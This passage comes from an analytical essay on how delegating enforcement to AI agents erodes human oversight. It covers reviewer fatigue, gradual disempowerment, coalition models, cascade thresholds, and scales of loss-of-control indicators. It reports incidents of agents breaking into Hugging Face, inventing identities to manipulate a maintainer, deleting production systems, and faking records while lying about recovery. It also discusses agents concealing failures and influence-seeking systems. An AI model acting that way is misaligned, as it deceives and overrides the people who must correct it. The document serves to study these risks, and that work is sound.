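Finally, the agent starts to issue orders that shut down unsafe factories, and an inspector can cancel any order within 30 days. This changes little if inspectors already approved nearly every recommendation, even though it looks like the moment when people give up authority. They lost the practical ability to overrule the agent at some unrecorded point while it was running the investigations, once too few of them had the time and experience to find its mistakes.

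European law addresses part of this problem. The EU's data protection law restricts fully automated decisions about people, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* explains that regulators do not accept a token human review. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data. The AI Act also requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, although the EU has postponed that duty. A court can easily check whether an inspector had the authority to overrule, but it would struggle to establish whether the inspector still had the knowledge after seven years of reading files.

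The inspectorate may still have been right to use the agent. It now punishes far more violations, which gives companies a stronger reason to comply, and the agent may be more consistent than a tired inspector. A second agent from another developer could recheck the files cheaply and warn the inspectors about omissions. This works as long as the two agents have different weaknesses. If both overlook the same hazard, every company with that hazard escapes punishment, and the inspectors have no independent way to find out.

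### How well do people review agents?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, sum up the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system can do, the less its operators practise, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. People also tend to accept a system's suggestions even when these are wrong, which researchers call automation bias. The World Economic Forum article recounts older flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots overlooked problems that the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts. They made such errors about 55% of the time, even when the information they needed was in front of them.

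Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger test involving an AI agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. In the test, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary permission requests, and only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

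The testers worked on practice projects where a mistake would not harm them, so they may have been less careful than with their own code. But real users also approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show how many dangerous ones get through. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work, which suggests people still pay attention when an agent asks them a few substantial questions.

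This supports the approach in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which accepts that people cannot approve every action of an agent that takes many steps. It recommends that people make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and reversible an action is, and that agents earn more autonomy by performing reliably. For the inspectorate, that might mean reviewing every order to shut down a factory but only a sample of small fines.

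The fall from 17% to 5% happened within single sessions, so it probably reflects fatigue or habit, and a rested tester might do better. There is less evidence on lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but those findings do not show whether an inspector can still run an investigation. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds "significant empirical gaps" in the field, because most work is conceptual or uses artificial tasks in controlled studies. The danger seems greatest for newcomers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skills that their older colleagues risk losing.

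### Do experienced users supervise less, or differently?

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts while the person tries to keep up with a plan of many steps.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions with its agents up to early 2026, offers some evidence that people adapt to delegation. New users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced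 users still oversee the agent, but do so by stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving every step.

This is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of whether users would catch a violation. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32%) or to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). A user who stops an agent because it is slow might not notice that it has copied a confidential file. The comparison is also between people with different amounts of experience, so some of the difference may arise because those who dislike delegation stop using the product early.

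Among agents that Anthropic's customers had built themselves, some form of human involvement was present in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, and in 73% overall. These are rough estimates, because an AI system made the classifications and could not see any review that took place outside the data. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Enforcement mistakes can be harder to undo than most bad code edits, because an inspectorate that wrongly closes a factory can't give back the weeks it lost.

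These figures are already partly out of date. In August 2026, Anthropic began making an automated check, instead of individual permission requests, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In the company's experiment, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the gap is so large that human approval of every command would be hard to defend as the safer choice. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

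The change also shows how people can give up authority without deciding to. A user who had never touched the settings approved each action in July but no longer did so in September. By then many users had also handed over much of their work, since Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

### When approval trains the agent

Poor review can also make agents worse. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback and judge agents partly by whether users approve their work. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training rewards the agent for those approvals, and the agent's reports become easier to skim but harder to question.

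In the inspectorate, for example, a file that lists three doubts about the evidence takes longer to review than one that lists none. If inspectors send back the doubtful file and approve the confident one, and the developer trains the agent on those responses, the agent will learn to leave the doubts out. The agent need not intend to deceive, and the developer may believe the agent is improving. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or substituting sources. An agent that can predict what reviewers will not check could do this with less risk of being caught.

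Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk but have not shown that it has begun. Developers can break it by comparing approvals with an independent measure of quality, such as whether a reinvestigation reaches the same result. Some developers are also replacing human feedback with AI feedback, which would limit the harm from tired reviewers but remove another chance for people to correct the system.

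A stronger objection is that well-aligned agents, which reliably do what people want, would make vigilant reviewers unnecessary. Such an agent would list its doubts even if the inspector disliked reading them. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet shown that such agents are possible, and that people's wishes conflict, so an agent that serves one person perfectly may fail another. The inspectorate also has a more basic reason to keep capable reviewers, because reviewers who cannot judge a file without the agent have to take its alignment on trust.

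### Why institutions have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this concern from single organisations to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders, so neglecting human needs for long would damage the systems themselves. If AI systems take over those roles, the second reason disappears and the first weakens, because strikes and boycotts no longer do much harm.

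For over a century, about 60% of US economic output has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. Companies therefore need people both as workers and as customers. If agents do most of the work, less money goes to workers, and businesses have less reason to produce what workers want. Competition speeds up the change. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes a hypothetical hammer manufacturer that could replace its line workers with robots and its office staff with AI agents. An owner who preferred to keep human managers would have to compete with factories that had none.

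States have needed citizens' taxes, labour and military service. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which is funded by income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore its citizens. Police officers, soldiers and officials can also refuse an order they consider wrong. For example, a minister who wants the inspectorate to spare a friend's factory must find inspectors willing to do it, and any of them might talk to a journalist. If an AI agent does the inspecting, the minister may only need to change its instructions.

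Culture has also depended on people, though less obviously. Ideas could spread only through people, so an ideology that ruined its followers' communities tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat ideas themselves, so an ideology's survival depends less on its followers. These systems may also produce better stories and explanations than people do, so losing influence over culture could feel like an improvement.

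Kulveit and colleagues think that these losses would reinforce one another. Suppose agents take over most paid work, and the state taxes the companies that run them to pay every citizen an income. Citizens may live comfortably, but the income makes them more dependent on the state, which now needs them less and depends on the companies for revenue. If a company asks for fewer inspections, the government has more to lose by refusing, and people without jobs cannot threaten to strike. Citizens may also learn about the dispute from AI systems that the same company provides.

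People could lose influence by delegating to AI agents even if no AI system seeks power. Every agent may do exactly what its principal asked, and every principal may have a good reason for asking. This differs from a treacherous turn, in which an agent hides its goals until it can win, so a test for deceptive agents could find nothing while people were losing influence.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people are prosperous but have little say, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Human enforcement could lapse under relative disempowerment, long before people became poor, and economic growth might hide the change.

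### Could people notice and resist?

People whose agents really serve them could be warned, for example, that a company's staff are losing an important skill or that a new law would weaken voters' influence. This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would go unnoticed. But an honest agent might also tell each company that it will lose customers if it alone keeps its human reviewers. All the companies could then understand the danger and still delegate, much as Al and Bob both violated the rule. Agents could help them negotiate a common limit, but someone would have to enforce it.

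The agents would also have to give the warning, and investigators found no agent in the Hugging Face attack that had tried to. Those agents were badly aligned, so this does not show that a well-aligned agent would stay silent, but it is a reason to test whether agents give warnings before relying on them to do so. Human employees sometimes report their employers to inspectors, and a factory run by agents may have nobody who would.

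Competition could punish bad delegation as well as encourage it. A bank whose agents approve worthless loans will lose money, and its rivals will learn from the mistake. This discipline works well only when the company that delegates also bears the losses. The bakery chain profits from its agent's collusion until an authority intervenes, so competition rewards it for keeping the agent. An inspectorate has no competitors, so it could keep using a poor agent for years unless voters, courts or journalists noticed.

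The link between economic usefulness and political influence may also be weaker than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Pensioners do little paid work, but they vote, and governments avoid upsetting them. Norway was already a well-established democracy when it became rich from oil, and it has remained one. Both examples suggest that strong institutions can outlast the conditions that helped create them. But pensioners live among working relatives who expect to grow old, and Norway still needs its citizens as workers and officials. No society has yet had a state that needs hardly anyone, so the argument for full disempowerment rests on analogy. The evidence for its early steps is firmer and includes the reviewers' failure to catch most dangerous commands.

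### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American research organisation RAND, propose a way to measure the loss in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make collective decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any member would stop it being decisive. They track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many humans and AI systems belong to them.

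Suppose a panel of five people at the inspectorate decides by majority whether to shut down a factory. Any three members are enough to decide, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions. The inspectorate then gives the seats to AI agents one at a time.

| Seats held by agents | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of agents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
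| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each agent takes a fifth of the seats from people, but people's power to decide on their own falls much faster at the start. The first agent removes six of the ten coalitions that could decide without an agent's support. After the third, although the voting rule has not changed, people cannot decide anything without an agent's support, and the three agents can outvote them.

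Agents that reason alike make the loss more abrupt. If two of the five members are copies of one model that always vote the same way, they win with the support of any one of the three people, who must be unanimous to beat them. With three copies, the model decides every case. This is an example of the end state that Moon and Boudreaux identify, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. A human dictator would also fit that description, so who belongs to the coalition matters as well as how many coalitions there are.

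Moon and Boudreaux call giving agents votes "AI enfranchisement". Another route is disenfranchising people. If the inspectorate abolished two seats because agents now prepare the files, the panel would still be all human, but it would have only three members, any two of whom could decide.

Agenda control, the remaining route, leaves every person's vote in place and changes the options. Suppose the three remaining members rank the possible penalties as follows:

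| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Close the factory | Fine | Warning |
| Ben | Fine | Warning | Close the factory |
| Carla | Warning | Close the factory | Fine |

Ana, Ben and Carla sit on a panel that chooses a factory's penalty by majority vote. Ana and Carla prefer closing the factory to a fine, Ana and Ben prefer a fine to a warning, and Ben and Carla prefer a warning to closing it. Whichever penalty the panel chooses, two members would rather have another. An agent that drafts the options can therefore get any result by leaving one out. If it omits the warning, the factory closes. If it omits the fine, the company gets a warning, and if it omits closure, the company pays the fine. The agent has less power when a majority prefers one penalty to both of the others, but it can still prevent that penalty by omitting it. Counting only the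 votes would not reveal this loss of human control.

### When can people take authority back?

In RAND's 2026 interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave an end state in which AI systems hold power. The systems would have to agree to return power, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and the systems might be so deeply embedded that removing them would be too costly and complex.

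The inspectorate's panel would not be in that position even if agents held all five seats, because parliament could appoint people again. The first of Boudreaux's obstacles arises only when the same coalition controls who may join it. That could happen if agents drafted the appointment rules, selected the candidates and advised the ministers who chose between them, and nobody else could do any of this without their help. Until then, only the other obstacles, skill and cost, apply.

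An agent that has made violations rare may be fairly easy to remove. The inspectorate's capacity would fall from 40,000 cases a year to 1,000 if it returned to manual investigations, but a small staff is enough when there are few violations. Removing the agent would be much harder if violations were still common, or if the companies' own agents could quickly produce new ones.

The staff would also need to know how to investigate. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, and that organisations plant errors to test whether reviewers catch them. If five of the 50 inspectors always worked without the agent, they could complete 100 investigations a year and train their successors. That would use a tenth of the inspectors' time on work the agent does more cheaply, and the benefit would be hard to prove to a finance ministry unless the agent failed.

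## Can slow erosion end in a sudden break?

An inspectorate whose staff can no longer investigate without an AI agent may run smoothly for years. This dependence matters only when the agent fails or companies find a new way to break the rules, but enforcement could then end within days. Gradual erosion and a sudden break may therefore be stages of one process. If so, an authority that has survived many small failures cannot assume it will survive the next.

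### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. According to the decisive hypothesis, the cause is one abrupt event, typically the actions of a superintelligent system. According to the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken the systems a society depends on until a modest shock causes a permanent collapse.

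Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so these shortages did not lead to stricter rules. Once reserves were low enough, a shock could bring down the whole system.

An authority can lose its reserves in the same way. For example, a regulator might have enough spare staff to handle a surge of 100 urgent cases. If this reserve shrinks by ten cases a year and each year brings a surge of 35, the regulator copes with the first seven surges, while its reserve falls from 100 to 40. By the eighth, the reserve is down to 30, so some violations go unpunished. If those violations push the market past its tipping point, compliance collapses. People would probably blame the eighth surge, although it was no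 larger than the previous seven.

### How a disturbance becomes a collapse

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, which studies how connected parts of a system affect one another, to divide a collapse into four steps:

- A perturbation is the initial disturbance, such as a software fault in one AI model.
- The disturbance spreads through a network, for example to other systems that rely on the model.
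- In a cascade, failures cause further failures. One AI system may build on another's mistake, or a disturbance may return to its source and grow each time.
- In a transition, the whole system reaches a threshold and changes abruptly, like a glass that shatters under increasing pressure.

A superintelligent system would be a single source of disruption with access to almost everything, and each resource it gained would help it gain more. On the accumulative path, many AI systems cause separate disruptions that at first affect only parts of society. These disruptions then reinforce one another, and society becomes less able to correct them, though it may recover temporarily.

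Kasirzadeh illustrates this path with a scenario set in 2040. Fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers attempts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

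This scenario only weakly supports the accumulative hypothesis because its trigger is so large. An attack on the power grids of three continents might cause a catastrophe in a healthy society too. To show that erosion made the difference, Kasirzadeh would have to compare the outcome with that of the same attack on a stronger society. She presents the scenario as a thought experiment and proposes computer simulations to test the hypothesis.

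The four steps also apply to enforcement, which can fail after much less damage. If forged records become common, for example, each investigation takes longer, which could start the spiral of unpunished violations that Kleiman describes. A class of rules can stop binding this way while the rest of society works normally.

But the collapse Kasirzadeh describes is permanent, whereas a government can usually rebuild an enforcement authority if it still controls the budget and the courts. Enforcement failures also spread from one field to another only if the fields are connected. If a competition authority can no longer prove that flour buyers colluded, factory inspections continue as before. The inspections are at risk only if the competition authority and the factory inspectorate share something important, such as a court or an AI model that reads evidence for both.

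### Christiano's two-part account

Shared dependence on AI is central to *What failure looks like* (2019) by Paul Christiano, the researcher who warned in 2026 of a near-term loss of control. Christiano begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than the crimes it prevented. AI makes this problem worse because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep whichever improve the figures. Eventually, law enforcement might reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding its own failures.

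People can correct this for a while by choosing better measures. But Christiano expects the system to become too complex for them to correct without AI, which would again pursue something easy to measure. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will get richer for a time.

Erosion could therefore make an authority's statistics look better. Suppose the inspectorate judges its agent by how many accidents factories report. The agent might discover that factories report fewer accidents when the forms are longer, and so lengthen the forms. Officials would then see accident figures fall even if more workers were getting hurt.

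Christiano also explains how this slow decline could end abruptly. Training favours AI systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to perform well because people give more influence to systems that do. Testing for cooperative behaviour may only teach such a system to appear cooperative. Christiano does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but finds it very plausible that it would by default.

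He expects the final collapse to come as a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. It would probably begin during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack, when society is least able to recover. The shock causes a few systems to fail. Their failures put more systems in situations that their training did not prepare them for, and frightened people make mistakes too. Influence-seeking systems also stop cooperating, because they now prioritize their position after the catastrophe over pleasing existing institutions.

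A correlated failure can be sudden even if no system seeks influence, since copies of one model may share an ordinary fault. But Christiano thinks the damage would be permanent because influence-seeking systems would remain afterwards and people could probably not get rid of them. The review by Uuk and colleagues found only weak evidence for the properties such systems would need. The argument that erosion could end in a sudden break is therefore stronger than the argument that nobody could reverse it.

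Christiano also worried that people might get no medium-sized warning. If they are good at stopping small failures, the first one they fail to stop could be enormous. In 2026 there was at least one medium-sized warning, the attack on Hugging Face, partly because OpenAI had not fully dealt with the smaller failures before it.

### When do leaders discover that they have lost control?

Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which armies, police forces and government offices gradually automate their work until leaders depend on a complicated system. One day, military leaders give an order and find that it is ignored. They may respond at once, but their response can fail for the same reason.

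These leaders may have lost control gradually over several years and discovered it in a day. Discovering it suddenly would not make the loss itself a sudden break.

The delay between losing control and discovering the loss depends on how often leaders tell the system to do something it would not have done anyway. If a minister only ever approves what the inspectorate's agent recommends, she learns nothing about whether she could stop it. If she overrules it once a year, and control is equally likely to lapse at any time in between, she would discover the loss after six months on average. If she overrules it once every ten years, the average rises to five years. A reliable agent makes the delay longer because she has less reason to overrule it.

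An order can also fail even if the agent doesn't resist. The minister might tell officials to switch the agent off, but they might restart it that afternoon because hundreds of factories need its approval to open the next day.

### Ten people and a protest

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) studies how such large changes can remain hidden and why revolutions that look inevitable afterwards surprise almost everyone at the time. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest.

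According to Kuran, people who dislike their government hide their views while the opposition looks weak. A slight increase in visible opposition can persuade some of them to speak out, which encourages others. In *Now out of Never* (1991), he uses this idea to explain the East European revolutions of 1989 and argues that people misled even themselves about whether an uprising could succeed.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the share of a group that must join a riot before that person does. Kuran gives an example of ten people deciding whether to protest. The last two rows of the table show his example, and the first two add an imaginary history.

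| Year | Thresholds of the ten people (%) | Average | Protesters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 50, 60, 70, 80, 80, 90, 90, 100, 100 | 72 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 30, 40, 50, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 57 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 1 |
| 4 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 46 | 9 |

In year 3, the person with a threshold of 0 protests alone. One protester is 10% of the group, which is not enough for anyone else to join. In year 4, one person's threshold falls from 20 to 10, so they join. The two protesters now make up 20% of the group, which brings in a third person, and the protest grows until it stops at nine of the ten people.

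The average threshold fell by 25 points over the first three years without any visible effect. It then fell by one more point, and nine people protested. If the ten people were companies deciding whether to break a rule, a regulator that counted only violators would have reported a violation rate of 10% three times and then 90%.

### How AI agents differ from protesters

Kuran's citizens hide what they think because they fear punishment. An AI agent may have nothing to hide, and its threshold can be unknown because it has never been in a situation where many others were breaking the rules. Kuran's explanation fits principals better, since a company may publicly support a rule but plan to ignore it as soon as its competitors do.

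Copies of one model may also have nearly the same threshold. Suppose nine of ten agents in a market are copies with a threshold of 10, and the tenth comes from another developer. The copies comply as long as the tenth agent does, but if it breaks the rule, all nine can follow at once. Kuran's protest needs eight further steps after the first protester, and the government could intervene at any of them. The copies need only one step, so the authority has much less time to respond. If a software update lowered the copies' threshold to 0, they would break the rule without waiting for the tenth agent.

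A little randomness can also start a cascade in a group that would otherwise never move. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* by simulating groups whose members sometimes act before their thresholds are met, or fail to act afterwards. In year 3 of the table, for example, the protest would spread to nine people if either of the two people with a threshold of 20 joined early. If those two were AI agents, each with a 1% chance of joining early on any day, the probability that at least one would join within 100 days would be 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

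Authorities can learn more about agents than the CIA could learn about Iranians. They can run copies of a model in a simulated market, vary how many other agents break the rules, and see when the copies join in. The results would be useful only if the copies behaved as they would in a real market.

### What would keep erosion gradual?

Separate markets can prevent a complete collapse but make a partial one more likely. Suppose the ten people in Kuran's example are companies, and an authority divides them into two markets of five, putting the five companies with the lowest thresholds in one market. Each company watches only its own market.

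| | Violators in one market of ten | Violators in two markets of five |
|---|---|---|
| Year 3 thresholds | 1 | 5 |
| Year 4 thresholds | 9 | 5 |

In year 3, one violator is 10% of the large market but 20% of the smaller one, which is enough to start a cascade there. The violations never reach the other market, so the authority does not lose all ten companies. Macy and Evtushenko likewise note that a cascade can stall when the next person to join sees only nearby members of the group. With separate jurisdictions, enforcement can therefore break in one place after another, which looks like gradual erosion at the national or international level.

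Erosion stays gradual only if authorities repair the damage quickly. If enforcement fails in one market a year and takes six months to restore, then on average fewer than one market lacks enforcement at any given time. If it takes three years to restore, about three markets lack it, and investigators must deal with them all at once.

Repairs can also hide erosion. The banks in Vredenburgh's example helped one another through shortages, which kept each problem small but did not restore their reserves. An authority could make the same mistake by borrowing investigators from another agency during each surge. This solves the immediate problem but leaves the authority with too few investigators of its own.

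Using different AI models reduces the chance that they all fail together. It also costs more, and officials have to understand several systems. The benefit may be small if the models share training data or rely on the same cloud provider.

### Can a break come without erosion?

A healthy authority could also lose control suddenly. In the earlier example, the regulator began with a reserve of 100 cases, so a surge of 300 in the first year would have overwhelmed it before any erosion. A jump in AI capability or a coordinated defection could have this effect.

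Some breaks that seem sudden may have a long history. Vredenburgh points out that decisive risk can also build up through many decisions. Each decision to develop or deploy a slightly more advanced AI system adds very little risk, so nobody sees a good reason to stop at that one. The authority's staff and skills may stay the same while the agents it polices become steadily harder to control.

Erosion in one organisation can also cause a sudden break in another. OpenAI's slow response to early warnings, for example, caused a sudden break at Hugging Face. Regulators who examine only the organisation where enforcement broke down could therefore miss the erosion that caused the break.

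### Does the combined theory predict anything?

A theory that allows for erosion, a sudden break, or one followed by the other could seem to explain any outcome. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that accumulative risk is too complex and unpredictable to be useful. She replies that its complexity is an advantage, because it encourages people to monitor how risks interact and watch for critical thresholds. Monitoring would help, but she doesn't say in her reply which observations would count against the hypothesis.

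Hindsight makes this problem worse. Kuran argues that a revolution exposes so many hidden conflicts that almost any writer can explain it afterwards. After a failure of enforcement, investigators would likewise find unanswered complaints and ignored alarms, but they might find just as many at an authority that never failed. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) uses computer simulations to test whether Kuran's model can explain why revolutionary cascades are possible but rare. A theory of enforcement should also explain why most authorities that ignore complaints and alarms do not collapse.

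Predicting the exact date of a collapse may be impossible. Kuran's *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995) argues that revolutions will continue to surprise people, and the regime-change game also leaves the timing of an attack open. Granovetter showed that a small change in one person's threshold can stop a cascade. In a group of 100 people, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99, everyone joins. If the threshold of 1 is raised to 2, only one person joins. Macy and Evtushenko found that some randomness in individual behaviour makes such outcomes less sensitive to small differences between groups, so forecasts about many similar markets may be more reliable than a forecast about one.

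Real events are harder to predict than either model suggests. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) argues that popular accounts of the Arab Spring left out important parts of Granovetter's theory. The same could happen with AI agents if regulators treated invented thresholds as measurements. The models show that a small change can have a large effect, but not that real markets are close to such a change.

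The combined theory predicts that the same shock should do more damage where staff have lost skills, violations have gone unpunished or many organisations rely on one AI model. If healthy and weakened authorities fail equally often, prior erosion is not the main cause. If weakened authorities lose control gradually even after severe shocks, erosion does not usually end in a break. The EU's national authorities could test this, because they will enforce the same AI Act with different staff and tools, and a fault in a widely used AI model would affect many of them at once.

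## What warning signs does each path give?

An authority needs early warning of how low its reserves are so that it can rebuild them before the next shock. Most of the warning systems researchers proposed in 2026 monitor the behaviour of AI agents for warning signs.

### A scale from 0 to 5

During the Cold War, US intelligence agencies watched for preparations such as troop movements that might precede an attack. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt this method to AI for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They call a behaviour that would be worrying if it occurred an "indicator", and documented evidence that it has occurred an "indication". They propose seven indicators:

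- Scheming: secretly pursuing goals that conflict with instructions while appearing to comply.
- Manipulation: singling out vulnerable users or weakly supervised settings and exploiting them.
- Deception: creating false beliefs through lies or omissions.
- Self-preservation: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access, permissions, data or human help that the agent may not have.
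- Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing the wrong goal because it matched the right one in training. In one experiment, an agent learned to collect coins that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. When researchers moved the coins, it ran past them to the end.
- Model and behaviour drift: gradually losing safe behaviour during use.

Six levels show how far these behaviours have spread.

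| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in one system; indicators becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
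| 4, severe | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; behaviour that actively undermines safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale; or an AI system pursuing its own goals with effects that cascade through critical infrastructure |

The level rises when a behaviour moves from the laboratory into real use, when it recurs, and when several indicators appear together. At the top of the scale, the level depends on harm and on whether corrections still work. In February, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no position on the current level.

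### Where do the incidents of 2026 belong?

In August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three incidents at Level 2: the attack on Hugging Face, the breaches during Anthropic's tests, and AISI's cyber test. Its reasons were that the agents had reached real systems and that all three cases involved unauthorised resource acquisition.

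The wording of the scale would also support Levels 1, 3 and 4. All the agents were taking part in tests, which suggests Level 1 if "controlled evaluations" includes tests that go wrong. In the Hugging Face case, the Institute for Security and Technology found unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation, and two indicators in one system are a criterion for Level 3. In AISI's test, the Institute found unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation in the agent that invented identities to win over a software maintainer, and three indicators in one case are a criterion for Level 4. The framework joins its criteria with semicolons and "and/or", so it is unclear whether an incident must meet one or several.

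An older case raises the same difficulty. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a coding agent that wiped a company's production database in 2025, created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. They associate this behaviour with deception, self-preservation and scheming. If three indicators in one case are enough for Level 4, the world had reached it before they published the scale. A regulator that tied emergency powers to Level 4 could end up in court over whether the world had reached it.

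The scale also leaves out enforcement. All seven indicators describe the agent, and none records whether anyone traced a violation or penalised the principal. If a safety inspectorate's agent always followed instructions, the inspectors could lose the ability to overrule it while the scale stayed at Level 0. A market could have many Level 3 incidents and still have effective enforcement, as long as the authority dealt with each one.

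Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that a loss of control may take a form nobody foresaw, that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and that agents can act faster than people respond. The scale therefore gives the most warning at its lower levels, but the evidence at those levels is also the easiest to dismiss.

### What can outsiders see?

*Signals in the Noise* (June 2026) asks whether people without access to AI companies could use open-source intelligence, the analysis of public information, to detect a loss of control. It draws on 14 interviews with specialists in fields such as AI security, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigations. The interviews took place under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids revealing who said what. The rule encouraged the specialists to speak freely, but it prevents readers from judging how much each of them knew.

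The study uses two threat models that roughly match the two paths. In the "power-seeking agent" model, an agent escapes its environment and gathers resources on its own. As of June, AI systems had not fully demonstrated the capabilities this requires, but the attack on Hugging Face showed some of them less than three weeks later. In the "institutional compromise" model, an organisation deploys an agent legitimately, the agent exceeds its intended limits, and people check its work less and less. This requires no new capabilities, so the study recommends focusing on it in the near term.

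An outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 illustrates institutional compromise. A coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the production environment, which disrupted the service for 13 hours. Tests before deployment could easily have missed this problem because it arose from the combination of the agent, its task and the system it was working on.

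The study lists 12 traces that such agents might leave. The table shows the six most useful for comparing the two paths, with the study's ratings.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users publish, showing an agent disobeying or manipulating them | High | High |
| An agent doing far more than its task requires, or using great sophistication for a trivial goal | High | High |
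| Network traffic to the companies that run large AI models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what an agent is really doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other computers | Low, but high with a regulator's access | High |
| Purchases, budgets and official filings that show an institution relying more on AI | High | Medium |

Traffic to AI companies matters because most capable agents have to contact a large model every time they reason, and only a few companies run such models. The study describes this traffic as the most reliable point of detection in the infrastructure. It also claims that outsiders can monitor the traffic without privileged access, which is hard to reconcile with its observation that cloud providers are the ones who can see it. Even with monitoring, the July agents' requests would probably have looked normal, because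 the agents worked for the company that ran their models.

The warning sign of excessive sophistication fits the July attack much better, since hundreds of agents broke into a company to pass a test. But to recognize it, an observer would have had to know both what the agents were doing and why. Hugging Face could see the intrusion but not the test behind it. OpenAI had both pieces of information but took nine days to connect them.

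According to the study, its methods are exploratory and nobody has validated them against real incidents, because there were no confirmed cases when it was published. The summer's incidents now make a partial test possible. Researchers could mix traces from those incidents with records of ordinary activity and measure how often an analyst who did not know which were which identified the traces correctly.

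### Counting what users report

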